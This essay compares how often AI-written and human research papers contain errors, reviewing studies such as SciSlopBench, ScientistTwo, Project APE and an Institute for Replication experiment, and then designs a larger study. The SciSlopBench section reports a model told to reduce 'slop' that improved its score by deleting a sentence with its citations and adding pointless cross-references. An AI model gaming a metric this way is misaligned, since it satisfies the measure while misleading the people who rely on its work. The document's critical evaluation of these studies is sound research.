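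Of 552 abstracts written by AI agents and reporting null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. For human papers, *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals, and *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined statements in abstracts.

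| Papers | What the researchers counted | Share that claimed no effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, 2026 | Abstracts with null results | 68% |
| Psychology, 2009–2021 | Articles whose discussion covers a non-significant finding | 76% to 85% |
| Animal cognition | Interpretations of non-significant results in abstracts | 29% (18 of 63) |

The agents look slightly better than psychologists and much worse than researchers in animal cognition, but neither comparison is fair. A discussion section is longer than an abstract, so it gives an author more chances to make the mistake. Murphy and colleagues also counted any wording that suggested the effect doesn't exist. When they counted only explicit claims about the population the study was meant to describe, the share fell to between 54% and 62%.

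The animal cognition figure is the closer match because it concerns abstracts, but it comes from a lenient rule. The researchers classed the sentence "These results suggest capuchin monkeys do not engage in indirect reciprocity" as suitably cautious. A stricter reader might call it the same mistake, more cautiously worded, and could object to most of the other 44 statements the researchers excused for the same reason. One team could settle this with little work by applying the same written rule to agents' and people's abstracts.

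The 68% is also hard to reconcile with the agents' two-point lead on claim calibration. The judges may have rewarded papers for sounding modest. Only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, and a claim that "the method had no effect" sounds modest even when the evidence is too weak to support it.

### Accepted papers as the human side

*ScientistTwo* compares AI-written papers with the human papers that supplied their research problems. Its system received 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences and produced papers on 86 of them. Two AI reviewers scored the AI and human papers. The system had used feedback from one reviewer, ScholarPeer, to revise its drafts, but not from the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

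| Reviewer | 86 AI-written papers | 107 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarPeer: average score | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| ScholarPeer: would accept | 92% | 74% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer: average score | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer: would accept | 72% | 88% |

The AI-written papers score higher than the human papers under the reviewer that helped revise them, but lower under the reviewer that had no part in the revisions. *ScientistTwo* reports human scores separately for each conference, and the averages above combine them. Its claim that the AI papers outscored human ones holds for the NeurIPS and ICLR papers, but not for the ICML papers under the Stanford reviewer. The comparison also leaves out the 21 problems on which the system failed.

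*ScientistTwo* includes an integrity audit that comes much closer to counting errors, but it covers only AI-written papers. Before the last refinement step, the description of the method didn't match the code in 11 of 49 papers. Afterwards, all 49 matched, and none of their 1,814 references were invented. The refinement steps targeted the same problems that the audit measures, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The human papers also had code, so running the audit on them would have allowed a comparison on at least one type of error.

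### Broken links in reasoning

*Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) introduces SciSlopBench, a set of 390 AI-written papers paired with human ones. Of the AI-written papers, 143 came from the automated system FARS and 247 were submissions to Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and reviewers.

Each human paper had to meet four conditions:

- It first appeared in 2024 or earlier, or an AI detector found at most 5% AI text in it.
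- A leading venue had accepted it for its main track.
- It made the same type of contribution as the AI-written paper, such as a new method or a survey.
- Its source files were complete enough to analyse.

A language model then looked for the candidate with the most similar research problem, starting with papers the AI-written paper cited. For 62 of the Agents4Science papers, on subjects such as physics and medicine, no candidate met the full rule, so Oh and colleagues relaxed it. That leaves 328 closely matched pairs.

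They scored both papers in each pair on six measures of what they call "scientific slop". The last column shows how often the AI-written paper had the worse score, with ties counted as half.

| Measure | What counts against a paper | AI-written paper worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-references | Sections, tables or figures that no other section mentions | 91% |
| Method figure | Content that isn't needed to show how the method works | 81% |
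| Citations | Sentences that cite a work without relating it to another | 79% |
| Examples | A table of results but no concrete input, output or case | 76% |
| Repetition | Sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section | 72% |
| Argument | Key claims in the introduction that come before their support | 59% |

The combined score picked out the AI-written paper in 86% of pairs, compared with 69% for the best ordinary AI detector they tested.

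These measures detect places where a reader can't see how one part of a paper supports another. They don't count errors, and a paper with excellent cross-references can still contain a false theorem. Such gaps might make errors more likely or harder to notice. Among human submissions to the ICLR conference, papers with worse slop scores received lower marks for soundness, but those marks are also impressions of quality, not counts of errors.

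The scores can also improve without the science improving. When Oh and colleagues told a model to reduce slop, it removed repetition from one paper by deleting a sentence along with its four citations. In another paper, it added pointless references to tables and sections throughout the conclusion.

Peer review probably explains part of the gap between the groups. Every human paper had passed review at a leading venue, but Agents4Science accepted only 48 of its 247 submissions. The researchers also read the human papers from their source files but reconstructed 229 of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs. Any cross-reference lost in the conversion would count against the AI. The conversion recovered nearly all the section headings in 18 papers available in both formats, which is reassuring, but headings are easier to recover than cross-references.

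SciSlopBench also raises a problem for studies with supposedly blind judges. Removing the authors' names doesn't hide which paper is AI-written if counting cross-references identifies it in nine pairs out of ten.

### Economics papers in a tournament

At the University of Zurich, David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab runs Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), in which AI agents download public data, analyse them and write economics papers about the effects of public policies. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that a language model then compares two papers at a time without being told which is AI-written. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for the paper it reads first. In February 2026, the AI-written papers won 3.5% of the time.

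By April, 981 AI-written and 41 human papers had competed. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, reports average Elo ratings of 1,263 for the AI-written papers and 1,743 for the human ones. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

With a gap of 480 points, an average AI-written paper would beat an average human one about 6% of the time.

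This result is weak evidence about error rates. The judge's instructions reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom as well as convincing methods, so a correct but dull paper can lose to a flawed but interesting one. The two groups of papers were also selected very differently. According to *Project APE*, a catalogue entry on the system, the published papers come from the *American Economic Review* and *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The project releases everything its agents produce, including failures. It also warns people not to base policy on the agents' papers.

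The judge may also recognise some of the published papers from its training data. Zampa found that AI-written papers did better on subjects that economists had already written a lot about. This could be another bias, if the judge rates papers on familiar subjects as more plausible. The 41 human papers showed no such pattern, so Zampa thinks it more likely that the agents do better work on familiar subjects, but with so few human papers, either explanation is possible.

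A human reader also had a low opinion of the AI-written papers. In 光明日报's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), an unnamed economist who had looked through almost all of the 200 or so papers then public compared most of them to the work of beginning graduate students. Many policy studies compare how outcomes changed in places with and without a new policy, which works only if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. The economist said that the agents often skipped the tests of this assumption or included them only as a formality. Skipping a test is a weakness rather than an error, and the economist knew that the papers were AI-written.

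### Teams that check published articles

Of these comparisons, only the one run by the Institute for Replication assigned people to conditions at random. It tested how well people and AI check research, not how well they write it. The organisers, Brodeur and colleagues, divided 288 researchers into 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social-science article, find coding errors and suggest further tests. At every event, two of the articles contained errors that the organisers already knew about but hadn't made public.

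Human-only teams couldn't use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
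| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of minor errors they found. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that teams with AI reported more false errors, so the AI-led teams' main problem was missing real ones.

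These figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whereas in 2026 Xu and Yang's workflow reproduced 94% of the political science papers whose files it could obtain. The finding about AI-assisted teams could still apply to newer models if the cause is that people check less carefully when they have help. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have shifted responsibility to the AI, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The design remains useful because it combines random assignment with errors the organisers knew in advance, so it shows what share of those errors each group missed.

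### How the studies compare

| Study | Same kind of work? | Judges unaware of the author? | What it measured | Correction for missed errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society study | Partly: same months, but less ambitious papers | Names removed | Ratings by two models | No |
| SciSlopBench | Mostly, but all human papers were accepted | Fixed rules did most of the scoring | Weak links between parts of a paper | No |
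| Project APE | No: all AI output against leading journals | Not told, but could guess | Wins in a tournament | No |
| Institute for Replication | Yes, but the work was checking | Teams knew their own condition | Coding errors found | Measured the share of known errors missed |

None of these studies counts confirmed errors in both AI-written and human papers. *ScientistTwo* doesn't either.

### The missing study

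A useful first study would compare how often AI-written and human preprints in one field have major errors. Machine learning is a good choice because many authors release their code. The study should include only papers, AI-written or human, that come with code and result files, since auditors in the test by Luo and colleagues did little better than guessing without them. Human authors who share their files may be more careful than others, so the result would apply only to that group.

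The AI-written papers should be a random sample of everything that many different systems have released. For each one, the researchers would look for a human preprint on the same problem with the same type of contribution. They could use the matching rule from SciSlopBench without its requirement that a leading venue accepted the paper, and they should use the first version of each preprint.

The same checkers would then examine both groups, and they should include programs that rerun the code and language models from several companies. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, although it was expensive per error found. A checker that finds fewer errors overall can therefore still be worth adding.

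To measure how many errors the checkers miss, the researchers would plant one major error in each of 200 more papers from each group and mix these copies in with the rest. People and several models should create the errors, which should include deleted information and numbers taken from the wrong run. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the mix in real papers. Correcting for each type of error separately could partly allow for this.

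Two experts would independently judge every flag, using only the passage and the evidence, without knowing which group the paper came from. The researchers would then divide each group's rate of confirmed errors by the checkers' sensitivity for that group.

### How many papers it needs

Major errors are fairly rare, so the study has to be large. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of papers needed in each group is approximately

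*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 6% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750 papers in each group.

This assumes the checkers find every wrong paper. If they find only half, the confirmed rates fall to 3% and 1.5%, and the study needs about twice as many papers.

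| True rates | Papers per group if checkers find all wrong papers | If they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 430 |
| 6% and 2% | 370 | 760 |
| 6% and 3% | 750 | 1,530 |
| 6% and 4% | 1,860 | 3,820 |
| 6% and 5% | 8,150 | 16,770 |

At a sensitivity of 70%, which the best systems have reached on planted errors, a study needs about 1,080 papers in each group to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 3%. Estimating the sensitivity from only 200 planted errors per group lowers the statistical power by about another three percentage points.

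Papers from the same AI system are also likely to share mistakes, so each extra paper adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of papers from each system and *ρ* is the correlation between papers from the same system. With 30 papers per system and a correlation of only 0.02, the AI group would have to grow from 1,080 papers to about 1,700. Taking fewer papers from each of more systems is better, and it also prevents one unusual laboratory from deciding the result, as one did in the Society study.

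The experts' work would be manageable. Suppose 6% of the human papers and 3% of the AI-written ones have a major error, and the checkers catch 70% of those papers and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag about 170 of the 2,160 papers. At two hours per expert for each flagged paper, that is roughly 700 hours. Rerunning the code could cost more. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals. At that rate, 2,160 papers would cost almost $800,000. Agents could do the first run much more cheaply and leave the failures to people.

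### Fixing the plan in advance

Before anyone sees a flag, the researchers should publish their definition of a major error, their rules for excluding papers and their main comparison. They should also say in advance how they will treat unresolved flags, and whether they will report the result with and without the system that contributed the most papers. Otherwise they could choose whichever version gives the more striking answer. Brodeur and colleagues published their plan after a pilot event and listed where they later departed from it. This is a sensible model because a pilot usually exposes problems with the definitions.

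The plan should also state what result would show that AI-written papers are no worse than human ones. Suppose the study confirms major errors in 45 of 750 human papers and 38 of 750 AI-written ones, and the checkers missed nothing. The AI's rate is 0.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. Researchers who concluded that the rates are equal would be making the same mistake that the agents made in 68% of those abstracts. If both rates are really 6%, the study would need about 2,200 papers in each group to show that the AI's rate is at most two points higher.

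A much smaller pilot could start with the 143 FARS pairs in SciSlopBench, since nearly all FARS papers come with code. If the checkers missed few errors, 143 pairs would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 8%. The human papers in those pairs had all passed peer review, so the researchers would first need to replace them with their originally posted versions.
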